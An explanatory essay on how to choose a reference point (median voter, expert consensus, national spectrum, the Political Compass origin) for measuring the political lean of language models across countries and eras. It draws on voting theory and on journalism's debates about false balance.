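# Choosing the reference point for political neutrality across countries and eras

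## What a political reference point is and why one is needed

People ask large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about elections, taxes and wars, and use them to summarise the news. Since the early 2020s researchers have tested whether the models' answers favour one political side, and most of the published tests place the models somewhat left of centre. Governments and developers ask for politically neutral models or promise them. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. This definition does not specify where the middle between those viewpoints lies, and the middle differs between countries and changes from one decade to the next. Judging whether a model's political output is neutral therefore requires a reference point, which is the position or standard the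 output is judged against.

### Lean as a distance

A town is never simply forty kilometres away; it is forty kilometres from somewhere. Political lean works in the same way. It is the direction and distance of a model's output from a stated reference point:

lean = model's position − reference point

Suppose a questionnaire scores answers from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), and a model's answers average 4.5. In country A, the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side, scores 5.5, so the model leans one point left. In country B, the median voter scores 3.5, so the same answers lean one point right. A critic in A who complains of left-wing bias and a critic in B who complains of right-wing bias are both correct. If the developer responds to the critic in A by retraining the model to average 5.5, this removes the lean in A but doubles the lean in B.

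If A's median voter moves from 5.5 to 4.5 over the next twenty years, the same answers will then show a lean of zero in A. Someone who saw only the two results, −1 and then 0, could not tell whether the developer had corrected the model or the electorate had moved.

The printed midpoint of the scale, 5, is another possible reference point. Relative to it, the model leans left by half a point in both countries and both decades. That figure is stable and easy to compute, but it reflects the questionnaire as much as the model, because an electorate's middle need not be at 5.

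### Four candidates

The US left-right axis orders parties, voters and statements from liberal to conservative as Americans use those words, with Democrats on the left and Republicans on the right. Pew Research Center built a quiz on this axis from its 2012 survey of American political values. It chose questions whose answers correlate with party identification, gave more weight to those that correlate more strongly, and set zero at the average registered voter's score. The quiz's axis and zero point therefore reflect American politics in 2012.

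The median voter can be found in any country with an electorate and a usable scale. Its appeal as a reference point comes largely from the median voter theorem, which concerns the position that wins majority votes. However, many voters may not share the median voter's position. In British survey data from June 2020, published in The Political Quarterly, as many people agreed very strongly with redistribution as placed themselves in the middle, and almost as many were at the opposite end of the scale.

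Expert consensus is the view shared by most qualified specialists on a question that evidence can settle. It applies to one question at a time and doesn't need a left-right scale. A model is neutral on whether vaccines cause autism if its answer matches what the evidence supports, regardless of which party welcomes that answer. This standard is meant to prevent false balance, which presents two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Specialists can also describe the consequences of different inheritance tax rates, but their agreement about those consequences does not settle which rate a country should choose.

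A national spectrum is the range of positions held by the parties or public of one country. An evaluator can use it to test a model's neutrality by checking whether the model's answers fall within the range, or by measuring how closely they match each party's positions. Voting advice applications, which are questionnaires that match a user's answers with the positions of parties or candidates in one election, provide ready-made material for the second test.

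### Why left and right do not travel whole

A single left-right scale often does not fit two countries, contrary to what the example of countries A and B assumed. "Left" combines views on the economy with views on culture, and views that go together in one country may not go together in another. The Political Compass, a website that publishes the best-known questionnaire in this field, gives two examples. France's National Front has a reputation as a far-right party, yet its economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the French Socialists'. Singapore has one of the freest economies in the world and a government that Human Rights Watch regards as deeply authoritarian. The site has an interest in promoting its own two-axis model, but political scientists draw the same distinction. *Core Concept "Political Compass"* (Petrik, 2010) presents Herbert Kitschelt's coordinate system, which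 has liberal, socialist, libertarian and conservative orientations instead of just left and right.

Averaging the economic and cultural dimensions can hide how a model leans on each. Suppose the invented model's 4.5 is the mean of a 3 on economic questions and a 6 on cultural ones, and the median voter is at 5 on both. People will encounter a model that leans two points left where parties compete mainly over wages and taxes, but one point right where they compete over immigration and family law.

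The issues that divide voters also vary by country. *The US Presidential Election 2024* (The Political Compass, 2024) includes gun rights and health care among those that divide Americans. In Britain, the large parties all support a tax-funded health service and none seeks to change the handgun ban, so an observer can infer almost nothing about how someone votes from their support for either. A questionnaire that scores support for public health insurance as left-wing will score most British Conservatives as left-wing on that question. Australians voted in 1999 on whether to replace the monarch with a president, a question with no American counterpart. Parties in Israel and Turkey disagree much more than Czech parties do about how far religion should shape the law.

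The choice of spectrum can change which party looks moderate. Election Compass USA, a questionnaire of 30 issue statements for the 2016 campaign, placed the presidential candidates by their programmes, websites and media appearances. LSE's *In the lead up to the 2016 election we can clearly see* (2016) describes the Democratic candidates as "rather detached from the political center" and the Republican John Kasich as having rather centrist stances. The Political Compass, writing about 2024, calls the Democratic ticket "centrist" and adds that it is "still to the right of many European conservative parties". The comparison is imperfect because the two judgements are eight years apart and concern different candidates. Still, the first is based on a map of American issues and the second on a comparison with Europe, and a model that echoed Democratic positions would be rated away from the centre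 by the first and centrist by the second.

### Position, treatment and effect

People who call a model neutral may be referring to the position it takes, how it treats each side, or how it affects its users.

Lean, as defined above, concerns position. Fisher and colleagues object that a political spectrum has no neutral point, since the moderate views between left and right are themselves a political position. They are right that a lean of zero is not the absence of a view, because a model with zero lean from the median voter has adopted that voter's opinions. But a model's distance from the median voter can still be measured.

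Treatment concerns how a model handles political views, regardless of which ones it holds. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of an AI-written encyclopedia with the human-written one, takes its definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's rule on neutral point of view. Under that rule, an article presents all significant viewpoints fairly and proportionally, takes no side, separates fact from opinion and does not exaggerate fringe views. Even-handedness tests also measure treatment, by checking whether opposed political requests get equal help, depth and quality. Neither approach places views on a political axis, but Wikipedia's rule still needs a reference point to determine which views are "significant" or "fringe" and what "proportionally" means, because a view held by a third of one country's parliament may have no advocates in another's.

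Two of the approximations to neutrality that Fisher and colleagues propose show the difficulty. Under "uniform neutrality", a model gives roughly the same output whatever metadata come with the question. If the metadata include the user's country, the model in the invented example passes because it scores 4.5 in both A and B, even though it leans left in one country and right in the other. "Reflective neutrality" gives each user a system that shares that user's bias, which in practice makes every person their own reference point.

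Neutrality of effect is the hardest of the three to achieve. Fisher and colleagues cite experiments in which politically slanted models shifted users' opinions, and they argue that even stating a fact can influence people. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that schools currently receive 30%, the model may seem to endorse that figure. Taking no position also has an effect, because it tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that he thought neutrality of effect impossible, because educational institutions inevitably influence the social climate around them.

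A chatbot that refuses every political question states no position and treats both sides alike, but it may still help the incumbent. Another could take exactly the national median position on abortion and still write much better speeches for one camp than for the other. Evidence about a chatbot's stated positions, its treatment of each side, or its political effects is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

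### Where a model's answers come from

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the program processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next word. It learns to reproduce the opinions in that text roughly as often and as fluently as the text expresses them. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of good replies, and commonly also use human ratings to make the kinds of reply that raters prefer more likely. Political slant can enter at either stage, through the choice of text or through the examples and ratings, and Fisher and colleagues note that this is often unintentional.

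Some evidence points to the second stage. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models from 2023 and early 2024 on 89 political statements, wording each prompt in 30 ways. The base models scored near zero, and the fine-tuned versions scored to the left of them in all three model families where the researchers had both. But the base models' scores may be misleading. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) also found base models near the centre on questionnaires, but measured a very mild left lean with three other methods. He suggests that base models often answer questionnaires incoherently, which could obscure a real lean.

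### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test, online since 2001, consists of 62 statements on subjects such as economics, society, religion and sex. According to *PRISM* (2024), respondents choose among four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site converts the answers into an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). For example, the response to "The freer the market, the freer the people" affects the economic score, and the response to "All authority should be questioned" affects the social score.

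Researchers adopted the test because it is short, free and yields two numbers. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) gave it to 24 models, which averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 newer models ten times each and found 96.3% of them in the libertarian-left quadrant. Because the scoring formula is proprietary, the researchers entered the models' answers on the official site and recorded the results.

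All of these scores are distances from the point (0, 0), which the compass's makers fixed when they chose the statements and decided how much each answer counts. Unlike Pew's zero, which would shift if American voters shifted and Pew ran its survey again, this point is not the average of any population. The compass's makers regard this as a strength. They describe the test as "applicable to all democracies", write of how far to the right the American "fulcrum" has swung, and reject calls to narrow the scale to fit prevailing politics. CelebrityTypes, which makes a competing questionnaire, replies in *Why We Made the Political Coordinates Test* (2016) that the compass measures all politics from a left-libertarian baseline, while its own test follows "the actual center of Western democracies". CelebrityTypes has a rival product to promote, and its centre for Western democracies taken together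 is also a point it chose.

An economic score of −3.69 shows that models answer to the left of the compass's origin. To know whether they also answer to the left of Canadians or Brazilians, we would need those populations' scores, which the test does not provide. This problem grows when researchers translate the statements. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) scored 62 statements in each of many languages and reports, for example, a mean of −2.49 in Portuguese and +1.22 in Northern Sotho. Both figures measure distance from the same "neutrality", with no adjustment for what speakers of either language think.

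Faulborn and colleagues object instead that the test is "not a scientific instrument." Its developers have published little about how they wrote the statements or on whom they tried them out, and some statements are loaded or irrelevant (one concerns astrology). The wording of a statement can also change whether a model appears left-wing or right-wing. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support, which counts as a right-wing answer. On the same subject, it gave a left-wing answer to an item from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of values, agreeing that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for.

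Their own measure uses both that survey and the compass. For statements coded left, they subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree, and they do the same for statements coded right. They then subtract the left result from the right one and halve the difference. The score runs from −1 to +1, and zero means that a model favours left-coded and right-coded statements equally. This is more transparent than the compass, but the zero still depends on which statements the questionnaire includes. Adding ten mildly left-wing statements that nearly everyone accepts would shift every model's score to the left, even though the models had not changed.

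Sakhawat and colleagues compared the compass's social axis with a test that separates attitudes to state authority from cultural progressivism. Across the models they tested, the compass's social score had almost no correlation with authority (0.05) and a fairly strong one with cultural progressivism (−0.64), so a "libertarian" score for a language model mostly reflects progressive views on culture. Scores also change for reasons that have little to do with politics. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that rephrasing the prompt changed them, and that fine-tuning on politically neutral text changed them no differently from fine-tuning on political text.

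Even a score near the origin may not indicate centrism. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) varied the format of its questions so that a model that ignores their content, for instance by always picking the same option, scores near (0, 0). A small model in the study, gemma-3-1b-it, scored there, and the study warns against reading this as centrism.

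## The median voter as the centre

Of the four candidates, the median voter has the most developed theory behind it. The economist Duncan Black published the median voter theorem in 1948, and Anthony Downs applied it to competition between parties in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). According to the theorem, the median voter's position cannot lose a majority vote against any other position, provided that opinion runs along a single line and each voter likes a position less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

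### The theorem step by step

Black imagined a committee choosing among motions by majority vote. *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that the members could sit in one room or live scattered across a constituency, so the argument also covers electorates. He assumed that the motions lie in order along a line and that every member has single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has one favourite point on the line and likes other motions less the further they lie from it on either side. The committee votes on every pair of motions, and Black looked for one that beats all the others.

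Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, gives the legal school-leaving age as a question on which such preferences are likely. Suppose five members favour the ages 14, 15, 16, 18 and 18. The median is 16. The member at 16 and both members at 18 would vote against any lower age, and the members at 14, 15 and 16 would vote against any higher one. The same reasoning applies to any odd number of members, n. The median is the favourite of member number (n + 1)/2 in the line, and that member and everyone on the far side from the rival motion make a majority. With an even number, the two middle positions can tie.

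Only the order of the favourites matters. If one of the members at 18 comes to prefer 21, the average favourite rises from 16.2 to 16.8 but the median stays at 16. Nor can a member who wants 14 change the result by claiming to want 10. This is useful in a reference point, because extreme answers to a survey can pull the average towards them but affect the median no more than moderate answers on the same side.

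Downs replaced the motions with parties that want to win office. Suppose two parties stand at 4 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and voters choose the nearer one. The party at 4 gets everyone left of 6. The party at 8 can win some of them by moving left, and if both parties keep competing, they end up at the median. Real parties often stop before reaching it, partly because their core supporters might not vote.

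### From winning votes to neutrality

An evaluator can estimate the median from surveys or election results without first deciding which policies are reasonable. The median is also not tied to any party, so it stays the same if a governing party moves right but the voters do not. Each country has its own median, so an evaluator can measure a model's lean in Turkey without applying American ideas of left and right.

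In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two options, majority rule is the only procedure that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. Social choice theorists call the equal treatment of options "neutrality". In Rawls's terms this is neutrality of procedure, and a procedure that is neutral in this sense can still select a position that suits one camp far better than another.

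Black's theorem identifies the median as the position that wins votes, but it does not show that the median is fair. Because a chatbot does not need to win votes, judging it by the median requires the further premise that a position no majority would vote to replace is a fair place to measure from. This standard also works only if such a position exists.

### When opinion does not fit on a line

A centre defined by the median voter may not exist even on a single issue. Suppose a country can stay out of a war, send limited aid or intervene fully. One voter prefers these options in that order. Another prefers limited aid, then full intervention, then staying out. A third prefers full intervention, then staying out, and ranks limited aid last because it is a half-measure. Staying out beats limited aid by two votes to one, limited aid beats full intervention, and full intervention beats staying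 out. The third voter's preferences have two peaks, one at each extreme, and no option beats both of the others. Black wrote that such cases are "by no means exceptional", but a few two-peaked voters in a large electorate may make little difference. *Partial Single-Peakedness* describes simulations by the political scientist Richard Niemi in which a consistent majority ranking of three options became more likely as the share of single-peaked voters rose and as the group grew.

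The median voter is harder to use as the centre when voters divide along a second dimension, as they do in real electorates. In most Western democracies, income still divides social democratic voters from conservative ones, while education divides green voters from supporters of anti-immigration parties.

Take three voters and two scales from 0 to 10, one economic and one cultural. Ana stands at (2, 2), Ben at (8, 2) and Carla at (5, 8), and each prefers whichever position is nearer. The median is 5 on the economic scale and 2 on the cultural scale, so a model at (5, 2) has zero lean on both. The voters' distances from that model and from two rivals are:

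| Model's position | Ana (2, 2) | Ben (8, 2) | Carla (5, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| (4, 3) | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| (6, 5) | 5.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Ana and Carla prefer (4, 3) to the supposedly neutral (5, 2). Ben and Carla prefer (6, 5) to (4, 3). But Ana and Ben prefer (5, 2) to (6, 5), which returns the group to its starting point.

In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when a position is safe from defeat, and *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended his result to electorates so large that voters form a continuous spread. The voters who want to move away from the position in any given direction must exactly balance those who want to move in the opposite direction, and no real electorate is likely to be so symmetrical.

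Without that balance, a series of majority votes can end far from where it started. Richard McKelvey first published on the problem in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he proved that a chain of majority votes generally leads from almost any position to almost any other. Someone who controls the order of votes could therefore lead an electorate from a moderate programme to an extreme one, with a majority approving each step. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (1982) sums up these results with the remark that majority rule "almost always" breaks down.

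A chain can exist without anyone being likely to follow it. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue that it is much easier to move a vote towards the centre than away from it, and that plausible procedures will probably end in the central area. They describe that area with a circle called the yolk, which is the smallest circle that meets every median line. A median line has no more than half the voters on either side of it. In the example, the yolk's centre is near (5, 3.9) and its radius is about 1.9. If opinion were perfectly symmetrical in Plott's sense, the yolk would shrink to a single point.

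Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, offer another solution, which is to raise the majority needed for change. They give conditions under which no alternative can defeat the mean voter's favourite position if a challenger needs 64% of the vote. This would justify using the mean voter as a reference point in several dimensions, but only for someone who accepts that a position can be central even when 60% of voters prefer an alternative.

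An evaluator could still take the median on each scale separately, as the (5, 2) model did, but the result depends on how the questionnaire defines its scales. Suppose another questionnaire has one scale for the sum of the economic and cultural scores and another for the economic score minus the cultural score. The three voters' medians on these scales are 10 and 0, which correspond to (5, 5) on the original scales, so the centre has moved three points on culture even though no voter's views have changed. With more than one dimension, it makes better sense to speak of a central region than of a median point. A study could reasonably conclude that a model sits well outside that region, but a reported lean of half a point may reflect only the choice of axes.

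### Majorities on separate issues

It might seem safer to give up on scales and check whether a model sides with the majority on each issue. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe identified the difficulty with this in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976). Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, illustrate her paradox with five voters and three unrelated yes/no issues:

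| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Agrees with the majority on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Voter 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| Voter 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Voter 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Voter 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Result | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | |

Yes wins on all three issues, but voters 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with two of the results. If a developer trained a model to give the majority's answer on every issue, three of the five voters would disagree with most of its answers. Those three would prefer a model that always answered No, so it would beat the first model 3–2.

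If the developer changes one answer so that the model says Yes, Yes, No, it agrees with voters 1, 2, 4 and 5 on two issues out of three. But it would lose a direct vote to the original model, because a majority wants Yes on the third issue. Baharav and colleagues prove in general that if all voters give the issues the same weights, a set of answers that no rival set can defeat must contain the majority's answer on every issue. Here the set of majority answers loses to its opposite, so every set can be defeated. They also show that checking whether an undefeated set exists is computationally very hard in general. For 62 yes/no questions, there are more than four quintillion possible sets of answers.

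The paradox cannot occur if the majorities are large enough, averaging at least three-quarters across the issues. In the example they average 60%. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) shows that it also cannot occur if every pair of voters differs on fewer than about 41% of the issues. Voters 1 and 2 differ on 67%. Baharav and colleagues describe a third case that rules it out, in which the questions can be ordered, after rewording some into their opposites, so that every voter's Yes answers form an unbroken run starting from one end. Opinions then behave much as they do on Black's line.

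Where the paradox does occur, a small change may be enough to resolve it. In *The Price of Majority Support*, Fritsch (2022) gives an example with nine voters and seven topics in which five voters reject the set of majority answers. Changing one answer wins majority support. In the worst case, a set of answers with majority support matches the majority on barely more than half the topics. On the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, with each answer reduced to agree or disagree, it would match the majority on 32 and depart from it on 30. Fritsch points out that the majorities in these worst cases are very slim, so siding with the minority on many topics matters less than it may seem. But Baharav and colleagues show that the guarantee of matching even half the topics disappears if people care about different issues. They cite a 2023 Pew study that found large partisan differences in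 what Americans consider important.

An evaluator can fix this by counting people as well as issues, which means calculating how many respondents agree with the model on most of the questions they were asked. This requires each respondent's full set of answers, not just the national percentages for each question.

### Whose median?

The median depends on whose opinions one chooses to count. In the United States, about two-thirds of eligible citizens vote in presidential elections and roughly half or fewer in midterms. If older people vote more regularly and hold more conservative views, the median voter will be to the right of the median adult, and further to the right in a midterm year. Counting all residents adds people who pay taxes but cannot vote. Most surveys leave out children, even though children will live with the policies longest.

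A company might prefer to use its own median user as the centre, since its users are the people who talk to its model. But if enough right-leaning users stop using a left-leaning model, the median user moves towards the model and the measured lean disappears. The company could then mistake the loss of dissatisfied users for an improvement in neutrality.

A developer with one model for every country may want to use the median of the whole world. That median depends heavily on whether people or countries count equally. Suppose the world had three countries, one with 100 million people and a median of 3, and two with 10 million people each and medians of 6 and 7. The median of the national medians would be 6, but the median person would be only slightly above 3 if opinions within each country clustered near its own median.

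India and China together have more than a third of the world's population, and the United States has about 4%. A population-weighted world median would therefore depend far more on opinion in Asia than on the arguments between Democrats and Republicans that shape most tests of political bias. On religion and sexuality, it would probably be much more conservative than the median in Sweden or the Netherlands, and Swedish users would find a model placed there far from centrist. The median has authority within a country because majorities there decide matters such as income tax and the school-leaving age, but no world electorate votes on these. A world median makes more sense for questions that states have to settle together, such as how to share the cost of cutting emissions.

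### Estimating the median across countries

Political scientists needed national medians long before language models existed, to study whether governments follow public opinion. The simplest method is to ask people to place themselves on a left-right scale. But "left" and "right" mean different things in different countries, and many people answer according to the party they support rather than the policies they want.

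Kim and Fording (1998), in *Voter ideology in western democracies, 1946–1989*, avoided surveys and estimated the median in 15 Western democracies from party manifestos and election results. Their method places each party on a left-right scale according to its manifesto and assumes that people vote for the nearest party. The boundary between two neighbouring parties' voters then lies halfway between the parties. Once the interval that contains the median is known, its position follows from:

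median = L + W × (50 − C) / F

L is the left edge of that interval, W is its width, F is the percentage of votes inside it and C is the percentage to its left. Suppose three parties at 2, 5 and 8 win 30%, 45% and 25% of the vote. The middle party's voters lie between 3.5 and 6.5, so the estimated median is 3.5 + 3 × 20/45, or about 4.8.

The method's weak point is that it infers opinions from votes. If a scandal costs the middle party ten percentage points and they all go to the party on the right, the estimate rises to 5.2 without any voter changing their mind about policy. Using election surveys from several countries, Warwick (2016) argues in *The Ideological Congruence Illusion* that such non-policy considerations strongly influence votes and can favour one side. Parties can also distort the estimate. If all three move one point to the right and keep their vote shares, the estimated median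 also moves one point to the right. This undermines the claim that the median belongs to no party, at least when it is estimated this way. *Measuring the Median* calls the method's assumptions "unquestionably incorrect, at least some of the time" and uses simulations to test how much the errors matter.

The approach has nonetheless spread because it needs no survey and can cover past decades. *The median voter data set* extends it to more than 50 democracies. Its series typically begin around 1950, though the American one begins in 1920. It also corrects for random error in the manifesto scores and gives a margin of error, so an evaluator can check whether a model's apparent lean is larger than the uncertainty about the voters. Referendums measure voters' positions more directly, because people vote on the policy itself. Swiss and American results both serve this purpose. Matsusaka (2026),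 for example, compared 4,192 votes by legislators in ten American states with the majority position in their districts on the same 33 laws.

Even a perfect estimate of the median doesn't show how far apart people are. *Ideological congruence and electoral institutions* (Golder and Stramski, 2010) examines "congruence", or how well representatives match citizens, and shows that findings can depend on how researchers define it. A study can compare a government with the median citizen or test whether a legislature reflects the whole spread of opinion. The same choice arises with language models. In a country where everyone stands at 5, a model at 5 matches everyone's position. If 45% stand at 2, 10% at 5 and 45% at 8, the same model still has no lean relative to the median, but it is on average 2.7 points away from the people it talks to. A fair account of opinion in the second country would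 include the views at 2 and 8, which few people at the median share.

### Misinformed majorities and outvoted minorities

Even an accurately measured median can be a bad guide on factual questions, because most voters may be wrong. The usual defence of majorities here is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about independent votes on a question with a right answer. With 101 voters, the majority will be right about 98% of the time if each voter has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Voters who have all heard the same false rumour don't meet the theorem's conditions, and a model that followed them would repeat the rumour.

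The other objection is that majorities can mistreat the people they outvote. In 1959 Swiss voters, all of them men, rejected votes for women in national elections by about two to one. A model with zero lean from that year's median voter would have opposed women's suffrage, though counting women as well might well have produced a different centre. But counting everyone doesn't always help, because a group that makes up 5% of the population can lose every vote about its own rights. The median also doesn't reflect how much is at stake for each person. In Black's theorem only the order of voters' favourite positions matters, which protects the median against exaggeration but also gives a mild preference the same weight as a desperate need.

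Defenders of the median can reply that locating the centre of opinion is different from endorsing it. A researcher who reports that a model stands one point to the left of Swiss voters in 1959 has not recommended closing that distance. This answers the ethical objections to using the median for measurement. The objections still apply when a developer trains a model until the distance is zero, because that model will argue for whatever the median voter believes.

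As a middle course, a model can take no position of its own and use the median only to decide which views to present as the two sides. This reduces the majority's influence but does not remove it. If a country's median is at 3, a balanced answer might weigh the case for 2 against the case for 4, leaving out the view of a reader at 7.

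## Expert consensus as the standard

The median voter is a poor reference point on factual questions, where specialists and the public can disagree widely. In 2014 Pew Research Center surveys, 88% of the members of a large American scientific association said genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. The US National Academies of Sciences reached the same conclusion as the scientists in a 2016 review.

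The argument for expert consensus starts from the premise that neutrality should never require a false statement. The facts about a food or a vaccine do not change when an election moves the median voter. Most evaluators can't assess the research themselves, so they take agreement among qualified specialists as evidence of what it shows. Most objections to the standard concern this inference. Agreement is stronger evidence when specialists have reached the same result by independent methods than when they have relied on one another's work.

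This standard measures lean as the gap between the confidence a model expresses in a claim and the confidence the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 95% confidence and the model presents the claim as 50–50, the model understates it by 45 points. Whether that helps the left or the right depends on which party welcomes the claim.

### False balance in climate coverage

Journalists who follow the norm of balance give roughly equal attention to the legitimate spokespeople on each side of a dispute. The media scholars Dunwoody and Peters described this as a substitute for checking whether claims are valid, because a typical reporter has neither the time nor the expertise to check them.

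*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) compared a sample of 636 news stories about global warming, published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002, with the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate research. Of the 340 stories that dealt with the cause of warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human activity and to purely natural fluctuation. Another 35% presented both but emphasised human activity, the approach the Boykoffs considered closest to the science. The rest split almost evenly between stories that stressed doubt and stories that mentioned only the human contribution.

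Most stories in 1988 and 1989 emphasised human activity, but balanced ones predominated from 1990. The Boykoffs attribute the change to the issue's growing politicisation and to a small group of sceptics whom reporters began to quote. Their benchmark is weakest for those early years, because the IPCC said in its first report in 1990 that natural variability could still largely account for the warming so far. It reported a "discernible" human influence only in its second report, in 1995. A balanced story from 1991 was therefore closer to the specialists' published view than the same story would have been in 2001.

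The Boykoffs also examined 367 stories about what to do. They found that 78% balanced cautious or voluntary measures against urgent or mandatory ones, and they counted this as bias too, on the grounds that scientists agreed on the need for mandatory action. As evidence they cited a 1990 declaration by climate scientists, which records what the scientists wanted governments to do, and the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which is an agreement among governments. In *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blogger at Inkstain accepted that false balance was a real problem but objected that the study had mixed scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. The objection is sound because no temperature record can show that compulsory limits are better than voluntary ones, so only the 53% figure supports a charge of false balance.

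### Due impartiality at the BBC

British broadcasters must show "due impartiality". *Section five*, the regulator Ofcom's rules on impartiality, defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the programme, so broadcasters need not divide time equally between views. On major controversies, they must include a wide range of significant views and give them "due weight".

The BBC was slow to apply this standard to climate science. A 2011 review for its governing body, quoted by Snopes (2018), found that some coverage still suggested a real scientific disagreement long after a consensus had formed. According to Ghose's *Report Faults BBC Science Coverage*, the reviewer made the same point about genetically modified food and the discredited link between vaccines and autism.

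In August 2017 a BBC radio programme interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former Chancellor and climate sceptic. He claimed that all the experts denied any increase in extreme weather, and that the average world temperature had fallen slightly over ten years. *Regulator finds BBC in breach of due impartiality rule* (Prosser, 2018) reports that Ofcom ruled both statements incorrect and found that the programme had not challenged them enough. Lawson had also said that "we" tax fossil fuels and subsidise renewable energy. Ofcom found no breach there, because the statement was correct for the United Kingdom, though not for the world. It assessed his claims one at a time and did not rule that a sceptic should never appear.

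In September 2018 the BBC sent its journalists new guidance, which Hickman (2018) published in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. Reporters no longer needed a "denier" for balance, any more than they needed someone to dispute the score of a finished football match. They could still invite sceptics to debate how fast the climate would change or which policies to adopt. This separated fact from policy, a distinction the Boykoffs had missed. The guidance also distinguished between scientists' high confidence that extreme events would become more common and their much lower confidence that climate change had caused any particular flood.

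Even so, the BBC may have misstated the consensus. Hickman showed the document to Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist and IPCC lead author, who disputed its suggestion that scientists agreed two degrees of warming would be "irreversible". An editor who follows the specialists still needs a specialist to explain what the consensus is.

Specialists cannot settle some decisions about balance. After a BBC documentary about Donald Trump, the former BBC adviser Michael Prescott argued for an equally aggressive examination of Kamala Harris. Prospect's *The BBC has bigger impartiality problems than its coverage of Trump* defends the BBC manager who rejected the idea. Whether two candidates deserve equal scrutiny depends on what each has done, which reporters can establish, and on how much each act matters, which no scientific panel can determine.

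### Deciding what is contested

In *The Uncensored War* (1986), a study of American reporting on Vietnam, the communication scholar Daniel Hallin described three spheres into which journalists sort opinions. The press critic Jay Rosen draws them as a doughnut in PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009). The hole is the sphere of consensus, where journalists treat ideas as plainly true and look for no opposing view. The ring is the sphere of legitimate controversy, where they apply balance. Hallin called it "the region of electoral contests and legislative debates" (quoted in Memex's *The ‘news agenda’, the public sphere and the Net*). The sphere of deviance is everything outside the ring, and journalists ignore or disparage the views there.

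The model describes how journalists sort issues, and Vietnam shows why their sorting is a poor guide to the truth. In an interview for Oxford Research Group's *The Media and War* (2018), Hallin said the media had followed policymakers, the public and the troops as each came to regard the war as unwinnable or senseless. Early coverage had treated opposition to the war as treasonous. Arguments against the war became respectable largely because powerful people had started to share them. Rosen believes the press has sorted issues badly and without much thought, although USC Communication Leadership reports that Hallin did not entirely agree.

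Two reporters following the same norm will differ on whether to interview a sceptic if one treats the human cause of warming as a matter of legitimate controversy and the other treats it as settled. Under Ofcom's rules, a party could similarly make a scientific finding "controversial" by disputing it, because the rules define a matter of political controversy as one that politicians, industry or the media are debating. Broadcasters would still have to report the finding accurately.

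Wikipedia's rule of due weight avoids this problem by giving each viewpoint space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of how many people hold it. The article on the Earth therefore need not discuss the belief that it is flat. But editors must first decide which sources are reliable. Suppose 60 outlets support one view and 40 support another. If editors declare 30 of the 40 unreliable, the second view's share falls from 40% to 14%, although nobody has changed their mind. English Wikipedia editors made a real decision of this kind in 2017, when they agreed to stop citing the Daily Mail in most circumstances.

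### A carbon tax, taken apart

Most political questions, such as whether a country should tax carbon dioxide at $50 a tonne, combine facts with values. Specialists can estimate how far the tax would cut emissions and raise petrol prices, which households would pay most and how much damage each tonne does. But they cannot determine from those estimates how much today's taxpayers owe to people who are not yet born.

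The two kinds of question meet in the discount rate, which economists use to compare future damage with present costs. A standard formula is:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the expected growth rate of consumption, which is a forecast. η reflects how much less an extra dollar matters to a richer person. δ is the rate at which a person's welfare counts for less merely because they live later, which is a moral judgement. Suppose two economists agree that g is 1.5% and η is 1, but one sets δ at zero and the other at 2%. Their discount rates are then 1.5% and 3.5%. The first values $1,000 of damage a century from now at about $226 today and the second at about $32, so they could disagree about the tax even if they agreed on every forecast.

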